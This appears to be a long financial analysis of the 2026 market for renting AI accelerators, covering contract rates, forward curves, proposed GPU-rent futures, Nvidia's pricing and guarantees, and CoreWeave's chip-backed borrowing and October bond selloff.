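| IREN with Microsoft | November 2025 | 5 years | $9.7m | $2.31 |

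The last column assumes 480 accelerators per IT megawatt and payment for all 8,760 hours of the year. SemiAnalysis' figures for large blocks of capacity give that density, and IREN's plan to run 140,000 GPUs on about 460 gross megawatts gives almost the same density. IREN also multiplies hourly prices by 8,760 to get annual revenue, but it adds storage and other services, so the column may slightly overstate rent for the chips alone.

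### How much of the difference is due to length

Microsoft's rate is 76% below CoreWeave's. Comparing contracts for one chip on one date helps show how much of that gap comes from the longer commitment. In November 2026 Silicon Data's B200 index put the spot price at $7.21 an hour. Its rate was $6.72 for a 12-month contract and $5.99 for a 24-month contract, which is 17% below the spot price. Sometimes a longer contract brings no discount. Cape Fear Advisors cites a case in which CoreWeave renewed some older A100s for three years on terms typical of a one-year contract.

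The signing date probably matters at least as much. Microsoft's contract dates from November 2025, just after H100 contract rates reached their low. CoreWeave's chief executive said prices were stable throughout 2025, according to MarketBeat (2026). In July 2026 CoreWeave raised prices by about 25% across its range, as Futurum's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* reports. In September it said customers were still signing at higher prices, according to Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave (CRWV) Is Charging More for AI Compute, and Customers Keep Paying*.

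The Nvidia contract is the best evidence that the date of a contract affects its price. It has the same builder, site and length as Microsoft's, but Nvidia agreed to it six months later and pays nearly twice as much. Nvidia also received rights over IREN shares, valued at $793.4 million. If all of that were a rebate on the rent, Nvidia would be paying between $14.0 million and $14.5 million per IT megawatt, which is still at least 44% more than Microsoft. IREN granted the rights in connection with the supply of GPUs, so treating them entirely as a rebate probably overstates the discount.

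Microsoft is also one of the safest borrowers in the world, whereas IREN lists start-ups such as Cohere, Perplexity and Figure AI among its recent customers. IREN pays about 7.1% interest on its loans for the Microsoft contract and 9.0% on loans for customers without an investment-grade rating. If IREN borrows $45 million for each megawatt and repays it over five years, the higher rate adds about $0.6 million a year, a small part of the gap of more than $10 million. The risk that a start-up fails before its contract ends probably adds more.

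The choice of chip doesn't explain Microsoft's low rate. Microsoft rents GB300 systems, whose accelerators are the same generation as the B300, and the B300 cost about 14% more per hour than the B200 in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes. The B300 also draws more power, so a megawatt powers fewer of them, which offsets some of the price difference when capacity is priced per megawatt.

The prices for CoreWeave and Microsoft may not be based on the same kind of megawatt. CoreWeave's $40 million is per megawatt of "power required to service clusters", which could mean either IT or gross power. If it means gross power and CoreWeave's sites resemble IREN's, the price would be $64 million per IT megawatt, or about $15.20 per GPU-hour. That is far above every published B200 index, so CoreWeave probably means IT power. Its price per gross megawatt would then be about $25 million, and Microsoft's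 would be $6.1 million. Jensen Huang said in Berlin in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure brings in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. His gigawatt is gross, so he was assuming 60% more revenue per megawatt than even CoreWeave's short contracts would produce.

### SpaceX's contracts and the right to leave

SpaceX rents accelerators to Anthropic and Google under contracts that run until 2029. Cape Fear Advisors calculated from SpaceX's filings that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per GPU-hour and Google about $11.46. At 480 accelerators per megawatt, these rates come to $22 million and $48 million per megawatt a year, close to the range of $22 million to $50 million that the bank HSBC estimated for the two deals. After an initial period, either side can end the contract on 90 days' notice. Both customers have these same exit terms, so Google must pay more than twice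 as much for another reason, perhaps the chip model or the signing date.

The 2029 end date is worth much less because either side can leave on 90 days' notice after the initial period. Suppose the market rate then falls from $5.27 to $3 an hour with two years left on the contract. Without the right to leave, the owner would collect an extra $2.27 for each of 17,520 hours, or about $39,800 per accelerator. With it, the customer can give notice and rent elsewhere, so the owner collects the extra money for only 90 days, or about $4,900. If the market rate rises instead, the owner can give notice and find a customer who will pay more.

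Each side is protected from price changes only for the notice period, so the owner has little reason to offer a long-term discount and the customer has little reason to pay extra for certainty. A lender also can't count on revenue from the later years. Cape Fear Advisors therefore groups these contracts with commitments of about six months, although SpaceX says they typically last three years.

Leaving is harder than this in practice. Moving a large training run takes time, and in a shortage the customer may find no equivalent cluster to move to. If the customer could leave but the owner could not, the contract would be worth more to the customer and less to the owner, who would need a higher rate to compensate. Microsoft's standard purchase terms allow it to cancel without cause, but its agreement with IREN excludes that clause.

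### Why IREN accepted the lower rate

IREN's data centre for Microsoft costs $14 million to $16 million per megawatt to build. The servers, which IREN is buying from Dell for $5.8 billion, add $29 million per megawatt, bringing the total to $43 million to $45 million. Cape Fear Advisors also cites a Bank of America estimate of $49 million per megawatt, or about $57 million for sites designed for AI. Huang's figure is $50 million. Divided evenly over five years, these estimates come to $8.6 million to $11.4 million per megawatt a year, so the $9.7 million Microsoft pays is roughly the cost of building the capacity.

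| Revenue per megawatt-year | Years to equal a $45m build cost | Years to equal a $57m build cost |
|---|---|---|
| $9.7m | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| $20m | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| $40m | 1.1 | 1.4 |

Revenue also has to cover running costs and interest. IREN expected a margin of about 85% before interest, tax and depreciation, which leaves about $8.2 million per megawatt a year. Repaying the $29 million for servers over five years at 7.1% interest takes about $7.1 million of that. The remaining $1.1 million is a return of about 7% on the data centre, before tax. This is modest, but the building should last much longer than five years. IREN will also still own the servers when the contract ends, and its return will be higher if they then earn more than their running costs.

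The contract also let IREN buy the servers with very little of its own money. Stock Analysis' *IREN Limited Earnings Call Transcripts* summarises the company's $3.6 billion loan as covering 95% of the capital cost. The loan covers 62% of the $5.8 billion, and Microsoft's 20% prepayment, about $1.9 billion, brings the total to 95%. IREN might have struggled to borrow this much against shorter contracts with start-ups, even at higher rents. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* argues that most banks still know little about the economics of AI clusters, so they rely on an investment-grade customer or guarantor.

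Rents had been falling for two years when IREN signed, and a five-year rate near cost protected it against further falls. Rents then rose, and most of the gain went to Microsoft. At IREN's more recent rate of over $20 million per megawatt-year, the same 200 megawatts would bring in at least $2 billion more a year. HSBC estimates that hyperscalers earn $17 million to $18 million per megawatt-year from their own customers, partly by selling shorter contracts to many smaller buyers. Microsoft could therefore earn nearly twice what it pays IREN, before covering its own costs.

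### How term rates imply future prices

A forward curve is a series of future hourly prices calculated from contracts of different lengths. A 24-month contract covers the same first year as a 12-month contract and one more year after it, so the two rates together imply a price for the second year:

second-year price = (24 × R₂₄ − 12 × R₁₂) / 12

R₁₂ and R₂₄ are the hourly rates for 12-month and 24-month contracts. With Silicon Data's November 2026 rates for the B200, the second-year price is 2 × $5.99 − $6.72, or $5.26 an hour. This treats a dollar paid in the second year as equal to a dollar paid in the first. Discounting the second year's payments at 10% lowers the implied price to $5.19.

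The same idea gives a price path within the first year. The spot price is $7.21 and the average over the year is $6.72. If the price falls in a straight line, it reaches $6.23 after 12 months. Real curves use more contract lengths and smoother methods to get the same information.

The curve also gives a rough estimate of what a five-year contract would have cost in November 2026. The second-year price is 22% below the first-year average. If the price kept falling by 22% a year, the five-year average would be about $4.37 an hour, or $18.4 million per megawatt-year. That is 39% below the spot price and almost exactly what Nvidia agreed to pay in May. A 39% discount would reduce CoreWeave's $40 million to about $24 million, so contract length would explain about half of the drop to Microsoft's $9.7 million. Extending a two-year curve to five years takes a lot of guesswork, but the discount would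 have to be 76% for contract length to explain the whole drop.

### Why the 2025 curve was wrong

In November 2025 Silicon Data's curve implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. The index reached $7.21, 84% higher. Silicon Data launched the curve as a product only in April 2026, so few customers probably relied on the earlier figure, and the company may have calculated it afterwards from old contract rates. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the curve is meant to represent the industry's "collective expectation" of on-demand prices, and by that standard the 2025 curve was badly wrong.

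The most obvious explanation is that buyers and sellers underestimated demand. Carmen Li told theCUBE that people in 2025 questioned the need for price indexes because they expected prices to keep falling forever. Later contracts also suggest that expectations changed. From May to November 2026, the B200's spot price rose by 28%, its 12-month rate by 22% and its 24-month rate by 14%, according to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*. Customers agreed to pay more even for two-year contracts, which would be surprising if they had expected the shortage all along.

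A discount for commitment probably explains some of the error, but not most of it. A cloud company may accept less than the rent it expects in exchange for certainty, or because a signed contract lets it borrow. The implied price would then be too low on average even if expectations were correct. But for this to explain the whole error, owners would have had to accept 46% less than they expected to earn. In November 2026 the implied second-year price was 27% below spot, and that gap includes any fall in rents that the market expected. SiliconANGLE also reports that some companies paid more than the on-demand rate to secure capacity for longer, which would make the curve too high.

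The third explanation is a thin market. Blackwell chips were still fairly new to the rental market in late 2025, so there may have been few long contracts from which to calculate a curve. The calculation also doubles any error in the 24-month rate, so a 10-cent error changes the second-year price by 20 cents. Even the spot price was uncertain. In Tunguz's figures from Ornn, the B200 price was only $0.28 above that of the older H200 in early March 2026, and $1.80 above it six weeks later.

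In a deeper market, traders who thought $3.91 was too low could have bought at that price and pushed it up. In 2025 they would have had to rent real accelerators for two years and sublet them. GPU-hours also can't be stored, whereas traders keep the present and future prices of metals or grain in line by buying them when they are cheap and storing them. A thin market can explain why the curve was noisy and why nobody corrected it, but not why rents then rose so much. Unexpected demand and less new supply than expected more convincingly explain most of the error.

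The latest curve could be wrong too. Working back from the November rates gives May rates of about $5.63 for spot, $5.51 for 12 months and $5.25 for 24 months. The implied second-year price therefore rose only 5%, from about $5.00 in May to $5.26 in November, while the spot price rose 28%. Buyers and sellers seem to have treated most of the increase as temporary, and the excess supply that The Information reported in late November partly supports that view.

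### Futures on GPU rents

In August, CME Group (2026) announced H100 and B200 futures that would let traders buy and sell future rents directly. Its New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX) planned to list a separate contract for each of the next 36 months, according to CME Group's notice to traders. Each month would have its own price, so nobody would need to infer a forward curve from rental contracts of different lengths.

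The futures would settle in cash rather than computing capacity. Suppose a start-up expects to need 100 B200s for one month next year. It buys 100 contracts, one for each chip, at $6.50 an hour. If the index settles at $8, the start-up receives $1.50 for each of 73,000 GPU-hours, or $109,500, which helps to pay its higher rent. If the index settles at $5, the start-up loses the same amount but can rent more cheaply. A cloud company would take the opposite side.

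Lenders could also use the futures to offset some of their losses if the GPUs securing their loans fell in value (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). But the futures would cover only three years, so a lender with a five-year loan couldn't protect the last two in advance. A start-up would still have to find accelerators, and in a sold-out market a payment of $109,500 might not get it any. A long rental contract guarantees the capacity as well as fixing the price.

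An exchange may list only futures that are not easy to manipulate. Because most rents come from private deals, the CFTC asks whether to allow futures to settle against data it may be unable to observe or verify. It also points out that some indexes use posted rates, which cloud companies set themselves. A cloud company that had bought 10,000 contracts would gain $730,000 from a ten-cent rise in the index. If its machines were all rented, it could raise its posted price without losing a customer. The CFTC also describes companies moving capacity between marketplaces, or refusing to rent it out while an index provider collects prices.

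CME Group and Silicon Data cite the same lack of transparency as a reason for the futures. Li said two companies could pay very different prices for identical capacity without knowing which had the better deal, and that a public benchmark would let them check. A traded price could help, but only if the index behind it is sound.

CME Group had planned to start trading on 5 October 2026. In August CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*). The following month Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that approval would not come in time. According to 정, the CFTC had extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November, saying the futures raised novel or complex issues. *CFTC weighs approach to compute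 derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports that on 29 October exchanges were still preparing to launch and the regulator had received more than 100 responses to its questions.

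## How Nvidia prices, allocates and guarantees its chips

Futures would protect an owner against falling rents, but not against paying too much for the machine. Most of the purchase price goes to Nvidia. On its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, Nvidia put its potential revenue at about $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell systems. At 480 accelerators per IT megawatt, that is about $52,000 per accelerator, including Nvidia's networking and other processors. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter to 25 October, so about $39,000 of the $52,000 remains after production costs.

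The buyer pays more than $52,000 because server manufacturers add parts and their own profit. IREN's order from Dell works out at about $60,000 per accelerator, and the British dealer quoted $75,000 for a B200 in a complete system. At $8.92 an hour, the highest of the early-December readings, a B200 brings in about $78,000 if it is rented all year.

### Testing the nine-month payback

Ornn estimates that at such rents a B200 earns back its purchase price in about nine months. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, reports the estimate but not the purchase price Ornn used. Nine months of uninterrupted rental at $8.92 an hour comes to about $58,600, which is close to IREN's bulk price. Ornn may therefore have counted only the server.

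The table adds the missing costs one at a time, at the highest and lowest of the December rents. Each accelerator needs about 2.1 kilowatts of IT power, or 3.3 kilowatts with IREN's allowance for cooling and the rest of the site. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs $195 a month. At Feng and Stiller's rates, staff and maintenance cost $219 a month (3.5% of capital a year) and data-centre space costs $313 a month ($150 per kilowatt). The interest rate is 9%, which Cape Fear Advisors says IREN pays on loans for its riskier customers.

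| Cost added | Months to pay back at $8.92 | Months to pay back at $6.62 |
|---|---|---|
| $58,600 per accelerator, every hour rented | 9.0 | 12.1 |
| Complete system at $75,000 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 15% of hours idle | 13.6 | 18.3 |
| Electricity | 14.0 | 19.2 |
| Staff and maintenance | 14.6 | 20.3 |
| Space in a data centre | 15.6 | 22.2 |
| Interest | 16.6 | 24.3 |

A payback of 17 to 24 months is still very fast for a machine that should last five years. A large buyer that pays $60,000 per accelerator would recover its money in 13 to 19 months. The payback time depends most on the price of the system and the hours it sits idle, while electricity adds less than a month.

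These figures assume that the rent holds for the whole period, which an owner relying on short rentals can't know. An owner could instead have signed a 24-month contract in November at $5.99 an hour. If the customer pays for every hour, the $75,000 system pays for itself in about 22 months rather than nine, just before the contract ends. A buyer who could get a B200 at the dealer's price could therefore recover its whole cost without relying on the spot price.

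Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, made a stronger claim than Ornn on the August call, saying he had heard that $50 billion data centres were earning back their investment in less than a year. But the figures he gave in Berlin in October, $40 billion of yearly revenue on a $50 billion investment, imply that this would take 15 months, even ignoring running costs.

### Why Nvidia does not charge more

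The forward curve implied that rents would fall, averaging about $4.37 an hour over five years. At that average, a buyer could pay up to roughly $93,000 for a B200 system, 24% more than the dealer's quote, and still break even on the costs in the table. If buyers instead expected to earn $8.92 an hour for all five years, they could pay roughly $225,000, and Nvidia's price would look far too low. Most of that apparent discount therefore reflects the market's expectation that the shortage will end.

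Even so, some excess demand remains. In August Nvidia said that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of its revenue in fiscal 2028, which covers most of calendar 2027, but that it had enough supply to grow only about 70%. Customers therefore wanted about 18% more than it could deliver. With the illustrative elasticity of −0.5 for GPU-hours, prices would have to rise 38% to remove that excess. The true gap may be smaller, because customers who expect rationing have reason to overstate their needs. Nvidia has also raised its fiscal 2028 forecast since then (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

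Nvidia plans to raise prices early in 2027, though apparently by not much more than its costs. Memory has become so expensive that the company expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January, then settle at 72–73%. Suppose a system sells for $100 and costs Nvidia $25 to make. If the cost rises to $28.50 and Nvidia adds the same $3.50 to the price, its profit stays at $75 and its margin falls to about 72.5%, the middle of the 72–73% forecast. The forecast is therefore consistent with Nvidia passing on its extra costs without taking more scarcity rent per system. This is only a rough inference, since memory prices may keep rising and the mix of products is changing.

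One likely reason for the restraint is that Nvidia sells to the same customers repeatedly. Three direct customers provided 44% of its revenue in the first half of the fiscal year, according to its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026. Direct customers include server manufacturers as well as cloud companies. Amazon plans to install another two million Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028. Nvidia can also charge these customers more by selling them a better product instead of raising the price of an existing one. Its potential revenue per gigawatt rose from $18 billion for the H100's generation to $25 billion for Blackwell, and is about $40 billion for the new Vera Rubin systems.

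A higher price would also encourage customers to design their own chips. An analyst on the August call pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both doing so, and that OpenAI had just claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that such chips serve one cloud or one service, whereas Nvidia's can do any AI work anywhere. Figures from secwatch.observer for the October quarter imply that Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers grew by about 71% in a year, while its other data-centre sales grew by 195%. Hyperscalers are the customers best able to replace Nvidia, so the slower growth in sales to them is consistent with customers turning to their own chips. But some of the other sales went to neoclouds that rent the chips to hyperscalers, and Nvidia had expected hyperscale growth to pick up once more Vera Rubin systems were available.

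Fear of antitrust action is a weaker explanation. Nvidia says competition regulators in Europe, Asia and the United States have asked about its GPU sales. A sudden price increase might draw more scrutiny, but a price that is too low forces Nvidia to ration chips, and regulators have also asked how it allocates supply. China's regulator has already preliminarily found that Nvidia discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them the degraded chips that American export rules required.

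The last explanation is that Nvidia fears a collapse. If it charged $225,000 and rents then fell, neoclouds that had borrowed to pay that price would default, and their chips would be resold in competition with new ones. Nvidia would still have to pay its own suppliers. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Of the July total, $267 billion fell due by January 2029, though Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of it before placing firm orders. Nvidia has lost demand suddenly before. In 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and orders of the H20, a chip for China, after the American government began to require an export licence.

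If Nvidia expects a collapse, it has more reason to charge less than it could now, because it would increasingly share in its customers' losses. It had $99 billion of equity investments in July, and it guarantees some customers' leases. A company that cared only about this year's profit would charge as much as possible before the collapse.

### Who gets the chips first

Nvidia has to choose who gets its chips when price doesn't decide. On the August call it described itself as a "neutral partner" to every neocloud and national AI project, but it gave no rule for dividing scarce supply. Huang said only that the company would disappoint customers if it didn't work hard to find more supply.

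The first companies to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems give some idea of how it chooses between customers. Nvidia announced in August that the systems were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Nebius, and it named the same five in its November results. CoreWeave and Nebius are far smaller than the other three, and Nvidia says it helped both build their businesses. Nebius was also due to be the first customer for the Groq 3 LPX, a system for unusually fast responses.

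If Nvidia sends chips to whoever can switch them on soonest, CoreWeave and Nebius could be near the front of the queue without any favouritism. Chips earn no revenue until they are in a building with power, and Huang said customers often have to secure sites two or three years ahead. Nvidia also says that neoclouds using its designs open capacity faster. But it might equally prefer customers that will never design a rival chip, and either policy could put the same companies first.

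Customers' contracts reveal more than Nvidia's general statements. IREN gave Nvidia share rights, which suggests that some neoclouds pay for access in ways that chip prices don't include. Nvidia says hyperscalers rent from neoclouds to supplement their own data centres. Google was among the first to receive Vera Rubin and still rents accelerators from SpaceX at a high rate, so even a favoured customer may be unable to get or house all the chips it wants.

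When Nvidia decides who receives chips first, it gives those buyers a scarcity rent that can be large. Suppose two neoclouds each pay $75,000 for a B200 and rent it out for five years, but one receives it a year before the other. Rents start at an average of $6.72 an hour and fall by 22% a year, as the November forward curve implied. Both neoclouds earn the same rents in years two through five, but the first also earns $6.72 an hour in year one, while the second earns about $1.95 an hour in year six. With 85% of hours rented, the first earns roughly $35,000 more per accelerator, or $350 million more for a cluster of 10,000.

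The first company to receive what Nvidia gives up may not keep it, as IREN's contract with Microsoft showed. Nvidia can also recover part of it through share rights, as with IREN, or through a share of the customer's revenue.

### What Nvidia has promised to pay

In spring 2026, Nvidia introduced a type of contract that includes revenue sharing. A neocloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent part of the capacity, typically for six years, if nobody else does. These promises totaled $36 billion in the July filing, and the first payments could come in fiscal 2028. They are a form of backstop guarantee, which is a promise to pay for capacity, or take it over, if its owner or customer cannot.

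Lenders usually want a neocloud to commit its whole site to one reliable long-term customer. Nvidia's minimum payment gives them enough security to lend without such a customer, so the neocloud can rent out capacity at higher short-term rates. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the company would "get paid twice", once for the hardware and again from the rent.

Under the resale clause, the neocloud can stop supplying Nvidia whenever it likes and sell the capacity to someone who pays more. Nvidia hasn't published the terms, but suppose it has promised $3 an hour and takes 20% of anything above that. If the market rate is $6, the neocloud rents to someone else, pays Nvidia 60 cents and keeps $5.40. If the market rate is $2, it supplies Nvidia and receives $3. Nvidia therefore tends to get the capacity when the market rate is below the promised price, which is also when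 its chip sales are likely to be weak.

By December, the reported maximum for these purchases had fallen to $32 billion, according to Сизов. Nvidia's commitment shrinks when outside customers take the capacity, which would be good news, but it also shrinks when Nvidia uses the capacity for its own research.

International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026) reports a separate maximum of $118 billion for guarantees of customers' obligations, mainly for sites and power. The equivalent figure in the July filing was $108.5 billion.

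| Nvidia's promise | Maximum | What triggers payment |
|---|---|---|
| Renting neoclouds' unsold capacity | $36 billion in July | The neocloud doesn't sell the capacity to anyone else |
| Guaranteeing neoclouds' data-centre leases | $3.5 billion in July | The neocloud defaults on its lease |
| Guaranteeing OpenAI's leases in Ohio | $105 billion | OpenAI defaults after a lease has begun |

*Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Nvidia originally considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for the Ohio campus. The guarantee it signed in August covers parts of the lease and power payments for 4.25 gigawatts of IT capacity, which SB Energy is building in nine phases. Nvidia's exposure grows as each phase opens, beginning in fiscal 2029, then declines over the 20-year leases. The guarantee ends early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit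 rating. In return, the campus will use Nvidia's systems almost exclusively.

Kress said in November that the guarantee would apply only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment were under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under its guarantees by 25 October, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026). After a default, Nvidia could take over the lease or have the landlord look for another tenant. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for certain losses, but it would be least able to do so if it had run out of money.

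### Circular financing or a shortage of capital

The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compares Nvidia to a central bank for neoclouds, which extend its market beyond the technology giants. Critics call the financing circular because Nvidia invests in an AI laboratory, the laboratory rents capacity from a neocloud, and the neocloud uses the income to buy more Nvidia chips. Nvidia's sales then overstate what customers would buy without its money. If the laboratory failed, Nvidia could lose both its investment and a source of demand, and might also have to pay on a guarantee.

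Tunguz (2026) adds that Nvidia has been giving buyers more time to pay. Its average collection time rose from 45 to 60 days in the July quarter, and customers owed it $63 billion. Nvidia attributes this to large orders from investment-grade customers. Those customers can borrow cheaply, so the extra time can't be relieving a capital shortage. It is closer to a discount of 0.2% of the price, which is 15 days' interest at 5% a year.

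On the August call, Kress anticipated the charge of circular financing. She said AI laboratories have customers waiting but not enough computing capacity, and can't get the long leases and cheap loans they need because they have grown faster than their credit records. She described Nvidia's risk as limited because other customers could use the same chips (Fortune, 2026). She expected laboratories that need Nvidia's financial support to provide about a quarter of its business in fiscal 2028. Based on the August growth forecast, that would be about $180 billion in sales.

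Nvidia says it can already sell every chip it can make, which is hard to reconcile with its defence that customers need its financial support because capital is short. If every chip would sell anyway, that support can't add many chips in 2027. It mostly changes who gets them, moving some from hyperscalers to customers with weaker credit. That may suit Nvidia, because the company would depend less on buyers that design their own chips. The defence is stronger for buildings and power, where a guarantee can get a site built that nobody else would finance, and for later years, when chips may no longer be scarce.

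Both accounts can be partly true, but some evidence would help show which matters more. If capital is the problem, outside customers should pay above break-even rates to rent the capacity that Nvidia has promised to buy. Nvidia's income from revenue sharing would be a better sign of this than the fall in its total commitments, because that income comes only from outside customers. Once the neoclouds that Nvidia backs have a record of paying, lenders should also start to finance them without its help. If Nvidia is propping up demand, it will have to rent more of the capacity itself, and its support will grow while rents fall.

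At the end of 2026, B200 rents were at least twice the illustrative break-even rate, which favours Nvidia's account of its neocloud deals. Those rents are much weaker evidence about the Ohio campus, where OpenAI's ability to pay matters most after 2028.

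## CoreWeave and the cost of borrowing against chips

Nvidia's guarantees help neoclouds that lenders would otherwise turn away. CoreWeave instead raised much of its money by borrowing against its chips and its customers' contracts. Its debt rose from about $25 billion at the end of March 2026 to about $47 billion at the end of September. Two weeks later, investors wanted a yield of 15% to 16% to hold its ordinary bonds, roughly twice the rate it was paying on its existing debt.

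### How a chip-backed loan works

The cloud company usually starts with a take-or-pay contract, under which the customer pays for capacity even if it goes unused. It then sets up a separate company to borrow the money, own the chips and receive the customer's payments. If the cloud company goes bankrupt, its other creditors should have no direct claim on the chips or the payments. Data Gravity's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), an investor's account based largely on company filings, traces this structure to a $2.3 billion loan that CoreWeave took out in August 2023. The investment firms Magnetar and Blackstone led the loan.

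The borrowing company draws the loan in stages to pay for servers. The lender funds only a share of their value, called the advance rate, which was reportedly about 70% in the 2023 loan. The rest comes from the cloud company or from the customer's prepayment. Once the servers are running, the rent covers running costs, interest and part of the principal, and the cloud company can keep what is left.

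The regular payments reduce the loan to zero before lenders expect the chips to become obsolete. 9fin reports that lenders worried most about what the chips would be worth later, and that full repayment helped ease this worry. One lender described demand for a CoreWeave loan as a "food fight".

Suppose a lender advances 80% of the cost of a $60,000 accelerator, at 7% over five years. The yearly payment is about $11,700. A contract at $3 an hour brings in $26,280 a year, or $21,280 after $5,000 of running costs, so the lender has a wide margin as long as the customer pays. If the customer stops paying, the lender's loss depends on how much of the loan is left:

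| End of year | Still owed, 80% advance rate | Still owed, 50% advance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% of purchase price | 50% of purchase price |
| 1 | 66% | 41% |
| 2 | 51% | 32% |
| 3 | 35% | 22% |
| 4 | 18% | 11% |

Data Gravity cites estimates that a two- or three-year-old cluster sells for 50–70% of its original price if the buyer takes it over while it is running. In a distressed sale that requires breaking up the cluster and removing the machines, it might fetch 30–50%. A lender that advanced 80% of the original price could just about recover its money after two years by selling a running cluster, but probably not by selling the parts. Advancing only 50% would protect the lender in most of these cases.

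### Why the customer matters more than the chip

Lenders have little evidence of what used accelerators sell for. The broadest public record that Data Gravity found covers 10,911 units over three years, worth $26.3 million, or about 1% of a single $2.6 billion CoreWeave loan. The real market is larger because the record omits private sales, but lenders can't easily check private sale prices.

A cluster's value also depends on the people who run it. McNulty (2026) points out in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* that about 9% of data-centre GPUs fail each year, and that a lender can't see how well the operators are handling the failures. Her example is a $5 billion loan to xAI, whose lenders have the right to take over a 200,000-GPU cluster and rent it out themselves. If they did, they would need a team that could keep it working.

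A contract with a large, solvent customer is much easier to value. After its first loan, CoreWeave took out loans of $7.5 billion in May 2024 and $2.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025. Its 2026 loans show how much the interest rate varies with the customer. Most of the rates below are a fixed margin over SOFR, an American benchmark for overnight lending, which was 3.65% in March 2026.

| Date | Size | Interest rate | Contracts behind the loan |
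|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | $2.3bn | 11–14% | Investment-grade customer |
| March 2026 | $8.5bn | SOFR + 2.25%, or 5.9% fixed | One hyperscaler |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $3.1bn | SOFR + 4.5% | Two customers below investment grade |
| August 2026 | $2.6bn | SOFR + 5.5% | Three-year contracts |

The rates and contracts come from Data Gravity. The sizes of the last two loans come from matching its list to the loans described in The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) and in the same publication's report on CoreWeave's second quarter. The match is probably right, because the three 2026 loans add up to $14.2 billion, the same as Data Gravity's total for CoreWeave.

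The loans differ in more than the customer, although Data Gravity calls this a controlled experiment because the borrower and the hardware stay broadly the same. The August loan also relied on shorter contracts, which leave more doubt about who will rent the chips afterwards, and investors had become more nervous about CoreWeave since March. The 2023 loan doesn't fit the pattern, because it cost 11–14% despite having an investment-grade customer, probably because nobody had lent billions against accelerators before.

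Loans to other companies support the argument. Nebius borrowed $775 million in July at 2.5 percentage points over SOFR. Lambda, a smaller neocloud that announced it had an investment-grade customer, borrowed $926 million in August at 3 points over. Both paid less than CoreWeave did on its loans for weaker customers. But Data Gravity reports that a small neocloud without an investment-grade customer still gets quotes of 8 to 9 points over SOFR, or about 12% in total.

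### What happened to CoreWeave in October 2026

Holders of CoreWeave's ordinary corporate bonds have no direct claim on the chips or contracts in its separate borrowing companies, and are repaid only if enough money is left for the parent. CoreWeave sold $1.75 billion of these unsecured bonds at 9.0% in the third quarter of 2025. In April 2026 it sold another $1 billion with a 9.75% coupon at 102% of face value, for a yield of about 9.3% (CoreWeave, 2026). The company had just expanded a contract with Meta by $21 billion, and The Information reported that investors wanted more of its debt than it had first offered.

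By late July some of CoreWeave's bonds had fallen below 90% of face value and were yielding around 13%. iTiger's *Escalating Capital Costs in the AI Arms Race* attributes part of the fall to the amount of AI debt on sale, and mentions reports that a hedge fund holding CoreWeave shares was selling its investments. The bonds then recovered somewhat.

CoreWeave's shares fell more sharply on 14 October, by about 15.5%, and its bond yields passed 15%. The next day the yield on its April bonds passed 16%, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026), a Reuters report. At that yield, a bond CoreWeave had sold for $102 was worth about $79.

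Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost around 10% of the insured amount per year. Reuters converted that into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, which is roughly what the price implies if lenders would lose half their money in a default. The actual chance was probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

Nobody identified a single cause. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) mentions a high inflation reading that morning, which briefly pushed the yield on ten-year US government bonds above 5.3%. But government yields fell back by the end of the day, while CoreWeave's did not. Semiconductor shares had already fallen for six sessions in a row, and several AI companies had delayed selling shares to the public. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that the market was misunderstanding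 a new kind of company.

The higher yield didn't change what CoreWeave paid on bonds it had already sold. Its interest cost was $846 million in the third quarter, or about $3.4 billion a year, according to *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026). That is 7.2% of its $46.9 billion of debt, though the true average rate is somewhat higher because CoreWeave took on some of the debt during the quarter. The danger is having to pay the higher yield when it borrows more or replaces old bonds. Operating income was only $207 million in the quarter, and CoreWeave planned to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and sites in 2026.

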